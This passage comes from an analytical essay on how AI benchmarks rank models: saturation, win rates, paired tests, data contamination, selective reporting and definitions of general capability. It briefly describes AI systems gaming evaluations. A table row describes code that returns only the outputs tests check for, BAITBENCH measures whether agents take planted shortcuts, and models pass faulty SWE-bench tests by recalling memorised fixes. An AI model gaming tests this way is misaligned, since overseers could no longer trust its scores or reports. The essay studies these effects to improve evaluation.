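The index also omits half of the definition of saturation, that top scores are near the ceiling. It substitutes the top score for the ceiling, so the leader always counts as having reached it. LiveBench, a benchmark with regularly updated questions, got an index of 0.99 with its top systems at about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge looks more like stagnation. And because the index uses only the first and fifth scores, a benchmark with one system far ahead can count as unsaturated even if the next four are too close to rank. This would be true of APEX-SWE after Claude Fable 5 arrived.

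*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time, and treats a benchmark as saturated when this approaches zero. This measure doesn't account for the number of items, even though a one-point spread is strong evidence of a difference on 100,000 items and no evidence on 50.

### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-based benchmarks, most of which came from 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Twenty-three researchers recorded properties of each benchmark, and the analysis used 14 of those properties. Saturation was high or very high on 29 benchmarks, including 14 where it was very high. The count of 29 includes some stagnated benchmarks and depends on the effective number of items.

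They then tested six expectations about what makes a benchmark saturate.

| Expectation | Benchmarks compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public benchmarks saturate faster than private ones | 56 public, 4 private | No meaningful difference |
| English-only benchmarks saturate faster than multilingual ones | 44 English-only, 16 multilingual | English-only ones were more saturated, but also 16 months older on average |
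| Human-written benchmarks hold out longer than synthetic ones | Expert-written, crowdsourced and synthetic | Expert-written ones were less saturated than others of similar age; synthetic ones were also less saturated, but new |
| Multiple-choice and other closed formats saturate faster than open-ended ones | 28 closed, 31 open-ended | No meaningful difference |
| Older and more popular benchmarks saturate faster | Ages from 1 to 114 months | A rise with age that was not statistically significant; no significant link to popularity at a given age |
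| Benchmarks with varied wording hold out longer than those built from templates | 46 varied, 14 templated | No significant difference |

The result for private benchmarks has attracted attention because many developers hide their questions in the hope of keeping their benchmarks useful for longer. Four private benchmarks are too few to test whether this works. Suppose that secrecy halved the chance of saturation, from 50% to 25%. At least two of the four would still be saturated about 26% of the time, and the private group would then look no better than the public one. The study therefore gives little reason to think that secrecy fails, and its advice not to rely on private tests alone goes further than its data. Whether private tests have benefits other than delaying saturation is a separate question.

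Age is a better-supported explanation, but not a strong one. The share of saturated benchmarks rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old, but chance could easily produce that difference in a sample of this size. When Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one statistical model, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors. Age could matter because developers have had longer to tune their systems to old benchmarks, or because old benchmarks are more likely to be easy by current standards, and the study can't separate these explanations.

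The link between the index and test size is partly built into the formula. With four times as many items, the effective number doubles and the score gap, measured in standard errors, grows by 41%, even if all the scores stay the same. An index of 0.78 would fall to 0.61, which would take the benchmark out of the "high" category. Larger tests do distinguish systems better, so it is right that the formula gives them a lower index, but the correlation is not independent evidence that they do.

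Expert-written questions may also delay saturation. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard remained unsaturated in the data despite years of use. But experts tend to write harder questions, and difficulty alone could explain the delay.

### Why saturation harms win rates in particular

A saturated benchmark has little effect on the gaps between the top systems' mean scores. If those systems all score between 95.0 and 95.5 on one benchmark in a suite of ten, that benchmark can change the gap between any two of their means by at most 0.05 points. But it affects a win rate as much as any other benchmark does, because a lead of a tenth of a point counts as a full win.

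If two systems are equally able, each has an even chance of winning any given benchmark. Over ten independent benchmarks without ties, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally likely sequences of wins and losses. A given system wins exactly seven benchmarks in 120 of these sequences, eight in 45, nine in 10 and all ten in one, so its chance of winning at least seven is 176/1,024, or about 17%. The chance that either system wins at least seven is twice that, about 34%, so a 7–3 result is weak evidence that the winner is better.

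With more competitors, the luckiest system tends to have a higher win rate. Among ten equally able systems on ten such benchmarks, the leader would have a win rate of about 66% on average.

Saturation can also hide a real advantage. Suppose system A is clearly better than B on three of ten benchmarks, and the other seven are saturated, so the winner of each is effectively decided by a coin toss. A is certain to win three and needs at least three of the other seven to finish ahead. It fails to do so in 29 of 128 cases, or about 23% of the time, even though B is not better at anything. Comparing mean scores would nearly always put A first, because the three real gaps would outweigh the seven tiny ones.

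Small differences in published scores can change a win rate substantially. R&D World (2026) collected developers' figures for several models in June, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview. Both models have scores on six of the same tests, using Mythos 5's single-agent score for BrowseComp, a test of web research. Mythos 5 won four, for a win rate of 67%. But it won BrowseComp by only 0.1 points, and lost by 0.2 on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and by 0.4 on OSWorld-Verified, which tests computer use. Different outcomes on those three tests could have put its win rate anywhere from 50% to 100%.

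### Confidence intervals and paired tests

The easiest fix is to publish a confidence interval with each score, but the simple formula is unreliable for scores near 100%. It gives a system that answers all 50 items correctly a standard error of zero, as if its ability were known exactly. The Wilson interval, which *MDGYM* (Kumar, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) used for a benchmark of molecular simulations, handles this case better. It runs from about 93% to 100%, so the perfect score is compatible with a system that fails one item in fifteen.

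Readers often conclude that two systems are tied if their intervals overlap. This is too cautious, because two independent errors partly cancel. It also ignores that the systems answered the same questions. A paired test accounts for this by using only the items that one system got right and the other got wrong.

Suppose two systems score 92% and 90% on the same 1,000 items. If we treat the scores as independent, the gap is 1.56 standard errors, which is not statistically significant. A paired test may give a different answer, depending on how often the systems disagree.

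| | A right, B wrong | B right, A wrong | Chance of so uneven a split if A and B are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar systems | 30 items | 10 items | About 0.2% |
| Dissimilar systems | 80 items | 60 items | About 11% |

A leads by 20 items in both rows. In the first, the systems nearly always succeed and fail together, so A solving 30 items that B misses, against 10 the other way, is strong evidence that A is better. In the second, they disagree more often, and an 80–60 split could well be luck. Top models often fail the same items, so a paired test can sometimes separate systems that the saturation index cannot, because the index is calculated as if their scores were independent. Outsiders could run a paired test only if leaderboards published results for each item.

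A leaderboard could then count a win only if the paired test is significant and call everything else a tie. With 20 equally able systems and ten benchmarks there are 1,900 comparisons, and a 5% threshold would still produce about 95 false wins by chance, far fewer than the nearly 1,900 under the usual rule. Another option is to resample the items many times and recalculate the overall win rate each time, much as Perlitz and colleagues did with HELM. The spread of the results gives an interval for the win rate, which shows whether first place is secure.

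These methods can show that a benchmark doesn't separate the top systems, but they can't make it do so. If two systems score 95.5% and 95.0%, and we treat the scores as independent, the benchmark would need about 14,000 items for the gap to be statistically significant. Writing harder items is usually more practical, because they spread the scores out. Akhtar and colleagues recommend both larger and harder tests, and suggest that a benchmark's makers decide in advance when they will revise or retire it.

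### Saturated and unsaturated benchmarks in autumn 2026

By autumn 2026, many of the best-known benchmarks could no longer rank the leading models. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models and combines the results into a headline index, replaced tests throughout the year. In January it removed MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), LiveCodeBench and the 2025 questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. VentureBeat explained that leading models had become too good for traditional tests to tell them apart. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as "saturated". *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reported that a score of 93.18% had ranked only second on one leaderboard in June.

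SWE-bench Verified had reached the same state. In R&D World's June figures, the top three models scored 95.5%, 95.0% and 93.9%. Kumar and colleagues describe the original SWE-bench as largely saturated. On the newer SWE-bench Pro, five models still ranged from 80.3% to 58.6%, although the top two were only 0.3 points apart.

A benchmark's disappearance from developers' reports is weaker evidence of saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU or MATH-500 scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, and warned that a developer may omit a test because of its cost or an unflattering result. Strong models score above 90% on MMLU, so saturation is the more likely reason for its omission. MMLU may still be useful for ranking weaker models, since saturation depends on which systems are being compared.

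Top scores on several newer benchmarks were well below the maximum, but that alone does not make a ranking reliable. The scores below come from Artificial Analysis and its announcement about GPQA Diamond, both from September.

| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gap | Is the gap significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (office workflows completed in full) | 657, run once | 41.6% | 32.1% | 9.5 points | Yes |
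| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work in a computer terminal) | 66, run three times | 59.1% | 52.0% | 7.1 points | Not shown |
| GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 100, run five times | 33.2% | 26.2% | 7.0 points | Unclear |

On AutomationBench-AA the gap is about 3.6 standard errors, strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra was better at those workflows. The gaps on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and GDP.pdf are harder to judge because repeated attempts at one task are not independent. Terminal-Bench 4.0 would effectively have 66 results per system if a system's three attempts at a task always came out alike, and 198 if they were unrelated. The gap is about 0.8 standard errors with 66 results and 1.4 with 198, so it is not statistically significant either way. GPT-6 Astra's 19.2-point lead over the older GPT-5.6 Sol is significant even with 66. On GDP.pdf the gap is between 1.1 and 2.4 standard errors, so whether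 it is significant depends on how closely repeated attempts agree. A paired test might settle both comparisons.

The size of the lead also depends on the scoring rule. Artificial Analysis uses a different AutomationBench-AA score in its index, which gives credit for partly finished workflows. On that score, GPT-6 Astra led its nearest listed rival, Grok 4.6, by a much smaller margin, 68.5% to 66.7%.

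In October Artificial Analysis (2026) also replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions. The exam did not appear saturated, as the highest score in R&D World's June table was 64.7%, from a model that could use tools. The firm did remove saturated questions from its own test of factual knowledge. For CritPt, a set of physics problems, it kept only 40 of the 70 problems in the new version because seven leading models had solved the other 30 on every attempt, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

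Removing such problems makes the gaps look larger without adding evidence. Suppose two models both solve the 30 easy problems, and solve 20 and 12 of the 40 hard ones. They score 71% and 60% on the full set but 50% and 30% on the hard subset. The difference is eight problems in both cases, and a paired test and a win rate each give the same result as before. Removing the easy problems does help a mean score, because the larger gap has more influence on it.

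Small differences can also come from how a benchmark is scored, not only from sampling noise. Claude Fable 5.1 declined some tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version before 4.0, and other Claude models answered in its place. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives a score of 85.02% with those answers included and 79.03% with them counted as failures. In R&D World's table, the four models with scores on that benchmark spanned only 5.3 points. The choice of how to score refusals could therefore move a model past several rivals, an effect that confidence intervals would not capture.

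## Contamination and other fit to the suite

Benchmark scores can overstate what a system is able to do even when the win rate reflects them accurately and the differences exceed noise. Suppose system A scores 85% on a benchmark and would score 78% on new items of the same kind and difficulty, while system B scores 82% and would score 80%. Leaving noise aside, 7 points of A's score and 2 points of B's come from fit to that particular suite, so A wins the comparison even though B is better at the task.

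### Four routes to an inflated score

A system can gain a score that its ability doesn't match in at least four ways.

| Route | Example | What would reveal it | Why systems may gain unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked test items (contamination) | The benchmark's questions and answers appear in the training data | A search of the training data, or a lower score on new items | Developers filter their data with different care |
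| Training on the task format | A developer trains a model on many thousands of multiple-choice questions | Putting the same questions in another format, or giving all systems the same training before the test | Some developers do it deliberately, others hardly at all |
| Choosing among variants by test score | A developer tests 20 versions and publishes the best result | A record of every version tested, or a second test on new items | Large developers can test more versions |
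| Exploiting flaws in the scoring | A program returns the few outputs that the tests check for, without solving the problem | Reading the answers, or adding stricter tests | Some systems look for shortcuts more than others |

Each route changes only the level of the scores if it helps every system equally, and can change the ranking if it doesn't.

The most direct check for leaked items is to search the training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning in different words. Comparing meanings matters because a search for matching text can miss a paraphrased test item, according to research reviewed in *BAITBENCH* (2026). Outsiders usually lack the training data they would need to run such a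 search. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that the developers of most language models publish no figures on the overlap between training and test data.

One way outsiders can still check whether a model has memorised test items is to hide part of each item, such as one of the answer options, and ask the model to fill it in. A model that succeeds more often than it could by inferring the hidden part from the rest of the question has probably seen the items before. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applied this test to Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three models filled the gaps much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. They had some success on the new items too, perhaps because the answer options followed a pattern, so a correct guess on a single item is only weak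 evidence that the model has seen it.

Flaws in scoring are harder to find from scores alone, because a shortcut and a real solution get the same mark. *BAITBENCH* plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks to measure whether AI agents take them.

A small experiment in *CoEval* (2026) shows how leaked items can reverse a ranking. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 200 public science questions until it had memorised them, then compared it with GPT-4o mini, a stronger model.

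| Model | 200 public questions | 100 new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before fine-tuning | 62.5% | 53% |
| Small model after fine-tuning | 100% | 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% |

The small model led by 15.5 points on the leaked questions and trailed by 7 on the new ones. With only 100 new questions, a 7-point gap could be luck, but the large lead had clearly disappeared. The fine-tuning also raised the small model's score on new questions by 21 points, more than half of its 37.5-point gain on the leaked ones. Training on test items can therefore teach a model skills that carry over to new questions, so finding leaked items in the training data does not show how much of the score comes from fit to the suite.

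### New tests built to match old ones

A more general way to measure fit is to write a new test that resembles the old one as closely as possible and compare the scores. This can detect leaked items and variants that scored well by luck, without access to the training data. It won't detect training on the format, because the new test has the same format.

In the best-known study of this kind, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been trying to beat for almost a decade. They drew new images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions. The new tests had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. Every model scored lower on them, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

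The drop has three possible causes: chance, adaptation to the old test images, and harder new images. The new tests were large enough to rule out chance, since their 95% confidence intervals extended only about one point either way. The newest models lost the least accuracy, whereas adaptation should have made them lose the most, because researchers had spent more years tuning them against the same images. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an early neural network fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, so the gap between them grew from 9.9 points to 18. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test.

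The order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues ranked 31 models on CIFAR-10 and more than 60 on ImageNet, and none of the 15 results they highlighted moved by more than three places. The largest moves were at the top of the ImageNet ranking, where the leader fell to third and the fourth-placed model rose to first, although both scored 72.2% on the new test.

Difficulty explains the drop better than adaptation does. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool of images, which differed in the share of hired labellers who had agreed that an image showed the labelled object. The models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test when average agreement was 73%, 3.2 points lower when it was 85%, and 2.1 points higher when it was 93%. The labels were correct in all three versions. A lower score on a new test is therefore weak evidence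 of adaptation unless the testers also show that the new items are no harder. Recht and colleagues could not rule out that adaptation had lowered every model's score by about the same amount, but a uniform loss would not change the ranking.

This is strong evidence that years of competition on one test need not make its ranking of models unreliable. However, nearly all the models were trained on the same set of images, which favours that result. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so one model's data may include far more of a benchmark than another's.

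Zhang, Da and colleagues ran the corresponding test on language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They hired people to write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, to match GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. To avoid the difficulty Recht and colleagues had met, they matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then tested the match with people. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier.

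Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. Most Phi and Mistral models did worse, whatever their size, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did about as well on both tests. The models whose scores fell most also tended to assign a higher probability to the exact text of the GSM8K problems, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that they had partly memorised the problems. But even these models could do arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, yet it still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

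The leading models may have shown little sign of fit because their developers filtered the data carefully, or because the models could solve the problems without remembering them. Zhang, Da and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of fit, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. If they are right, we can infer little from the result about harder tests, where even the best models can gain from memory.

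### The same method on harder problems

*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with competition mathematics. A language model turned each original problem into a template and wrote one program to pick new values for it and another to compute the answer. The new versions require the same calculation with different numbers, names and wording. Experts checked and accepted all 220 new competition problems. Sixteen models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then answered the old and new versions five times each.

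| Benchmark | Original problems | Average score, original | Average score, new versions | Models that scored lower | Rank correlation, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (easy, widely circulated) | 1,319 | 94.9% | 95.2% | 1 of 16 | 0.71 |
| Beyond-AIME (hard, less circulated) | 100 | 58.3% | 57.3% | 10 of 16 | 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 (hard, widely circulated) | 30 | 79.2% | 72.1% | 16 of 16 | 0.88 |
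| AIME 2024 (hard, circulated for longer) | 30 | 84.5% | 70.3% | 16 of 16 | 0.81 |

Scores on Beyond-AIME barely fell, which suggests that rewriting did not make the problems harder. The drop occurred only on problems that were both hard and widely available, and it was twice as large for the 2024 competition as for the 2025 one. The same pattern appeared when two other models wrote the new versions. The best explanation is that the models were familiar with the old problems. Cheng and colleagues point out that a test on problems published after all the models had finished training would confirm this.

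The evidence about the models' ranking is weaker. GLM-4.6 fell from a tie for fourth place to twelfth on the new AIME 2024 problems, and MiniMax M2 lost 29 points, twice the average loss. But each original AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a model can pass several rivals by solving one or two more. The rank correlation of 0.81 is also not much below the 0.87 on Beyond-AIME, where familiarity played little part. Some of the change in ranking on AIME 2024 is therefore ordinary noise from using new problems. MiniMax M2 is more convincing evidence that some models fit the suite more closely than others, because it also had the largest drop on AIME 2025.

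A model can show familiarity with a problem without reciting its answer. In the failures that Cheng and colleagues describe, models carried over a step from the original solution to a changed version of the problem where it no longer applied. For example, one model treated a new grid as square because the original was, when the new one wasn't.

### Training on the test task

A developer can also prepare a model for a benchmark without using any of its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" for any practice that draws on knowledge of the tests during training, such as adding question-and-answer exercises to the training data. They do not regard it as cheating, and compare it to training at altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers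 did not ban the practice, and other athletes took it up.

Developers can systematically select pretraining data that resembles a benchmark. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that scores a sample of 10 million documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A classifier trained on those scores then rates the rest of a much larger collection, and the developer trains the model on the highest-ranked documents. Even those documents were only moderately similar to the test items, so a search for leaked items would find little.

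Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect by testing 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices. Among models trained with the same amount of computation, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. After that, they found no significant difference between newer and older models.

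A further experiment separated the effect of question format from that of knowledge. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, two other question sets, a model is normally scored as correct if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the alternatives as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no advantage under this scoring. When the researchers instead listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as in MMLU, newer models pulled ahead by about as much as on MMLU. The questions had not changed, so memory of leaked items can't explain the difference. When the researchers removed the list of options from MMLU, the newer models' lead there disappeared. Much of that lead came from skill at answering multiple-choice questions, which is of little use to people who ask a model for information.

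The 19 points on GSM8K are harder to classify. A model trained on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems may be better at school mathematics, including problems it has never seen. Any such improvement counts as ability under the definition used here, not fit. Giving every model the same preparation removes this part of the gain too, because the other models catch up. The adjusted ranking therefore shows which model would be best after the same further training. That is useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model for its own work, but someone who will use the model without further training has more reason to look at the unadjusted scores.

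Equal preparation changed the 56 models' ranks by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and 4.8 on MMLU, with the largest changes being 21 and 16 places. Before it, Qwen 1.5, whose developer had included instruction data in its training, looked far better than Llama 2 and Pythia. Afterwards, the three families performed about equally for the same amount of training computation.

Equal preparation also makes benchmarks agree more. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned each model on a benchmark's own training material before testing it. Zhang (2026) reports that, across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between two benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's τ, was 0.52 without this step. With it, the average rose to 0.76, according to a summary by Paper Notes. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means that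 two rankings put 76% of pairs of models in the same order, and a τ of 0.76 means that they do so for 88%. Unequal preparation thus accounts for about half of the disagreements. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, using a method that needs no separate training data.

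A developer that has prepared its model for question-and-answer tests in general can improve its scores on most of a suite at once, and so raise the model's win rate. Testers who want to correct for this must do extra training and find suitable material for each task, which doesn't always exist.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how leaked items and faulty scoring can reinforce each other. OpenAI released this set of 500 tasks in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench to remove unfair ones, with three reviewers for each task. Each task is based on a real bug or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The system under test gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

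OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives as one reason that many of the hidden tests are faulty. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

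| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix under another name fails |
| Tests too wide: they check for additional features | 18.8% | The description covers one problem, but the tests cover three |
| Other | 5.1% | |

The audit covered tasks that a strong model found difficult, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. But the 82 tasks alone make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

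The other reason is exposure, since the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers, over up to 15 turns each, to see what they could reproduce. GPT-5.2 gave the correct fix for one task after seeing a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and fix from little more than an identification number.

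Exposure matters more when the tests are faulty. If the tests require the name `get_annotation`, a programmer who has never seen the official fix is unlikely to choose it, while a model that remembers the fix can use it and pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and the model mentioned in its written reasoning the software version that introduced the parameter.

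Later scores fit this account. The best published score was 80.9% when OpenAI made its statement, and by June 2026 a model had reached 95.5%. If that score covers all 500 tasks with their original tests, the model must have passed at least about 60 of the 82 flawed ones. Either the flaws were less of an obstacle than the reviewers thought, or the model filled in information missing from the descriptions, possibly from memory or by correctly guessing what the projects' programmers would have done.

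OpenAI's evidence casts more doubt on how high the scores are than on how the models rank. OpenAI gives striking examples from all three developers' models but no rate of exposure for each, so the evidence doesn't show that any of them had an advantage. OpenAI competes with the other two developers, though it also reported the problem in its own models and gave up a benchmark it had helped to create. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark. OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning turned up fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

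### Choosing the best of many variants

Even a developer whose training data contain nothing from a benchmark can raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose 10 equally able versions each have a true score of 80% on a benchmark of 1,000 items. Each measured score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 10 scores will average about 81.9%, which is about 1.5 standard errors above the true score.

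| Equally able versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 50 | 2.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of versions, but it can change the order of close rivals. Suppose a competitor has a single model with a true score of 81%. It would finish behind one version with a true score of 80% about 29% of the time, and behind the best of 10 such versions about 74% of the time. The advantage is often smaller in practice, because versions of one model tend to fail the same items, so their errors are not independent.

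Picking the best of several scores inflates the result more on a small test than on a large one. On the original ImageNet test, the best model's 95% interval ran from 82.5% to 83.2%, and picking the best of 100 equally able models would add less than half a point. This helps to explain why Recht and colleagues found so little harm from years of repeated testing. On a benchmark of 100 items, the best of 10 model versions, each with a true score of 80%, would average about 86%.

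The main public dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, which turns its users' votes between pairs of models into Bradley–Terry ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined 2 million of these comparisons. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased models privately and could then choose which to release. They counted 27 private models from Meta between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, as well as 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

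To see what selection could achieve, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, since each rating had a standard error of about 11 points and two identical models would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer can exploit this noise by publishing only the best of several results. The best of 10 identical copies would gain about 17 points on average.

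The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported inconsistent results, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena replied that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive after the release. LMArena's reply is a good answer for the part of the gain that comes from luck. Under a policy dated May 2025, if more than 10 models were tested privately in parallel, LMArena marks a score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes.

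LMArena also said that any developer may test several variants, and that helping developers find their best model is good. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed by LMArena's first reaction to the paper. He argued that developers who can submit dozens of models and keep the lower scores secret have an incentive to game the leaderboard, and that the public loses useful information about the other models.

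A model with a real advantage in pleasing voters keeps it when new votes are collected. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts with a language model as the judge. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought only limited benefits on other tasks, as expected from suite-specific fit. LMArena countered that the figures do not apply to its leaderboard because ArenaHard is a fixed test without human voters, but this makes them more relevant to fixed suites.

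Selection is also a greater problem for fixed suites because a developer can test as many versions as it likes on a public benchmark without permission, and no new votes arrive later to correct a lucky result. Rerunning the published model on the same items would remove only the luck that varies between runs. A version that won because the items happened to suit it would still win.

### If everyone adapts

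The main defence of benchmark rankings is that all developers adapt to the same well-known tests. Scores would then be too high, but the order could still be right. Developers needn't adapt equally, because a benchmark ranks two systems correctly as long as the difference in their ability is larger than any advantage the weaker one gets from fitting the tests better.

This defence works well for models whose scores are far apart. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, every model lost points on the new AIME problems, but the old and new rankings still largely agreed. The defence is weaker when a comparison mixes old and new models, because the newer ones are likely to have had more preparation, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found. It is also weaker when scores are close. On 14 of the AIME 2024 problems, the top four models were within 1.4 points of one another, while the average drop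 on new versions of the full set was ten times that. A small difference in familiarity would be enough to decide which of them ranked first.

Small differences in fit can affect a win rate more than a mean. Suppose model A is truly 2 points better than model B on each of ten benchmarks, but B gains 3 points from fit on six of them. B then leads by 1 point on those six and has a win rate of 60%, although A's mean is still 0.2 points higher. Against close rivals, broad preparation that adds a few points on many benchmarks is therefore a more efficient way to raise a win rate than training on a few whole tasks.

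Even when systems have adapted equally to a benchmark, it can rank them less reliably, because memorised items no longer distinguish one system from another. Suppose A can solve 70% of a benchmark's 1,000 items and B can solve 65%. If we treat their results as independent, B has less than a 1% chance of finishing ahead by luck. Now suppose both have memorised the same 800 items. Only the other 200 separate them, so the benchmark ranks them no more reliably than one with 200 items would. Their expected scores are 94% and 93%, and B's chance of finishing ahead rises to about 14%.

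## What general capability could mean

Even if a suite has no problems with aggregation, noise or fit, its scores only show what each system can do on its tasks. Whether the leader is also the most capable system in general depends on what "general" means. Researchers have proposed several definitions, which can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Win rate |
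|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 70 | 75% |
| Y | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 25% |

X has the higher mean score and wins three of the four tasks, so it ranks first by both usual methods. But X nearly always fails task 4, and Y has no comparable weakness.

### Average performance over stated tasks

The most direct definition starts from a task distribution, which is a collection of tasks with a weight for each. General capability is then a system's expected score on a task drawn from that distribution:

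capability = sum over all tasks of (weight of the task × score on the task)

If task 4 has weight *w* and the other three tasks share the remaining 1 − *w*, X's capability is 90 − 80*w* and Y's is 69. X is ahead as long as *w* is below 26.25%. With equal weights, X leads by one point, but if task 4 makes up 30% of the work, X trails by three.

To measure this, a suite needs either a random sample of tasks from the distribution or enough tasks of each kind for testers to apply the weights themselves. Adding more questions to the same few tasks is no substitute. If the four tasks above were a random sample from a large collection, X's mean of 70 would have a standard error of 20 points, because its scores vary so much from task to task. A thousand extra questions on each task would barely change that standard error, since the uncertainty comes from the tasks nobody tested.

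Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that evaluators measure this expected score, which they call generality, instead of intelligence. They separate generality from two assumptions that often accompany it: that a fixed set of tasks can permanently represent ability, and that a hidden trait explains success on all of them. For example, an engineer can judge a robot by how well it plays handball, badminton and polo without believing in "athletic intelligence".

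This part of the argument is convincing, because taking an average doesn't require a theory of intelligence. But Dhar and colleagues also argue that a mean alone is inadequate, because one system may fail only on the hardest tasks and another only on trivial ones. They therefore add a second measure, based on how success is spread across levels of difficulty, and call that generality too. They also claim to prove that testing on *n* tasks reduces the error by a factor of about √*n*, with the error shrinking as the total number of items grows. This does not follow from an earlier step in the proof, which includes an error that depends only on the number of tasks. The proposal removes a vague word, but evaluators still have to decide which tasks to include and how much weight to give each.

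### Performance over all computable environments

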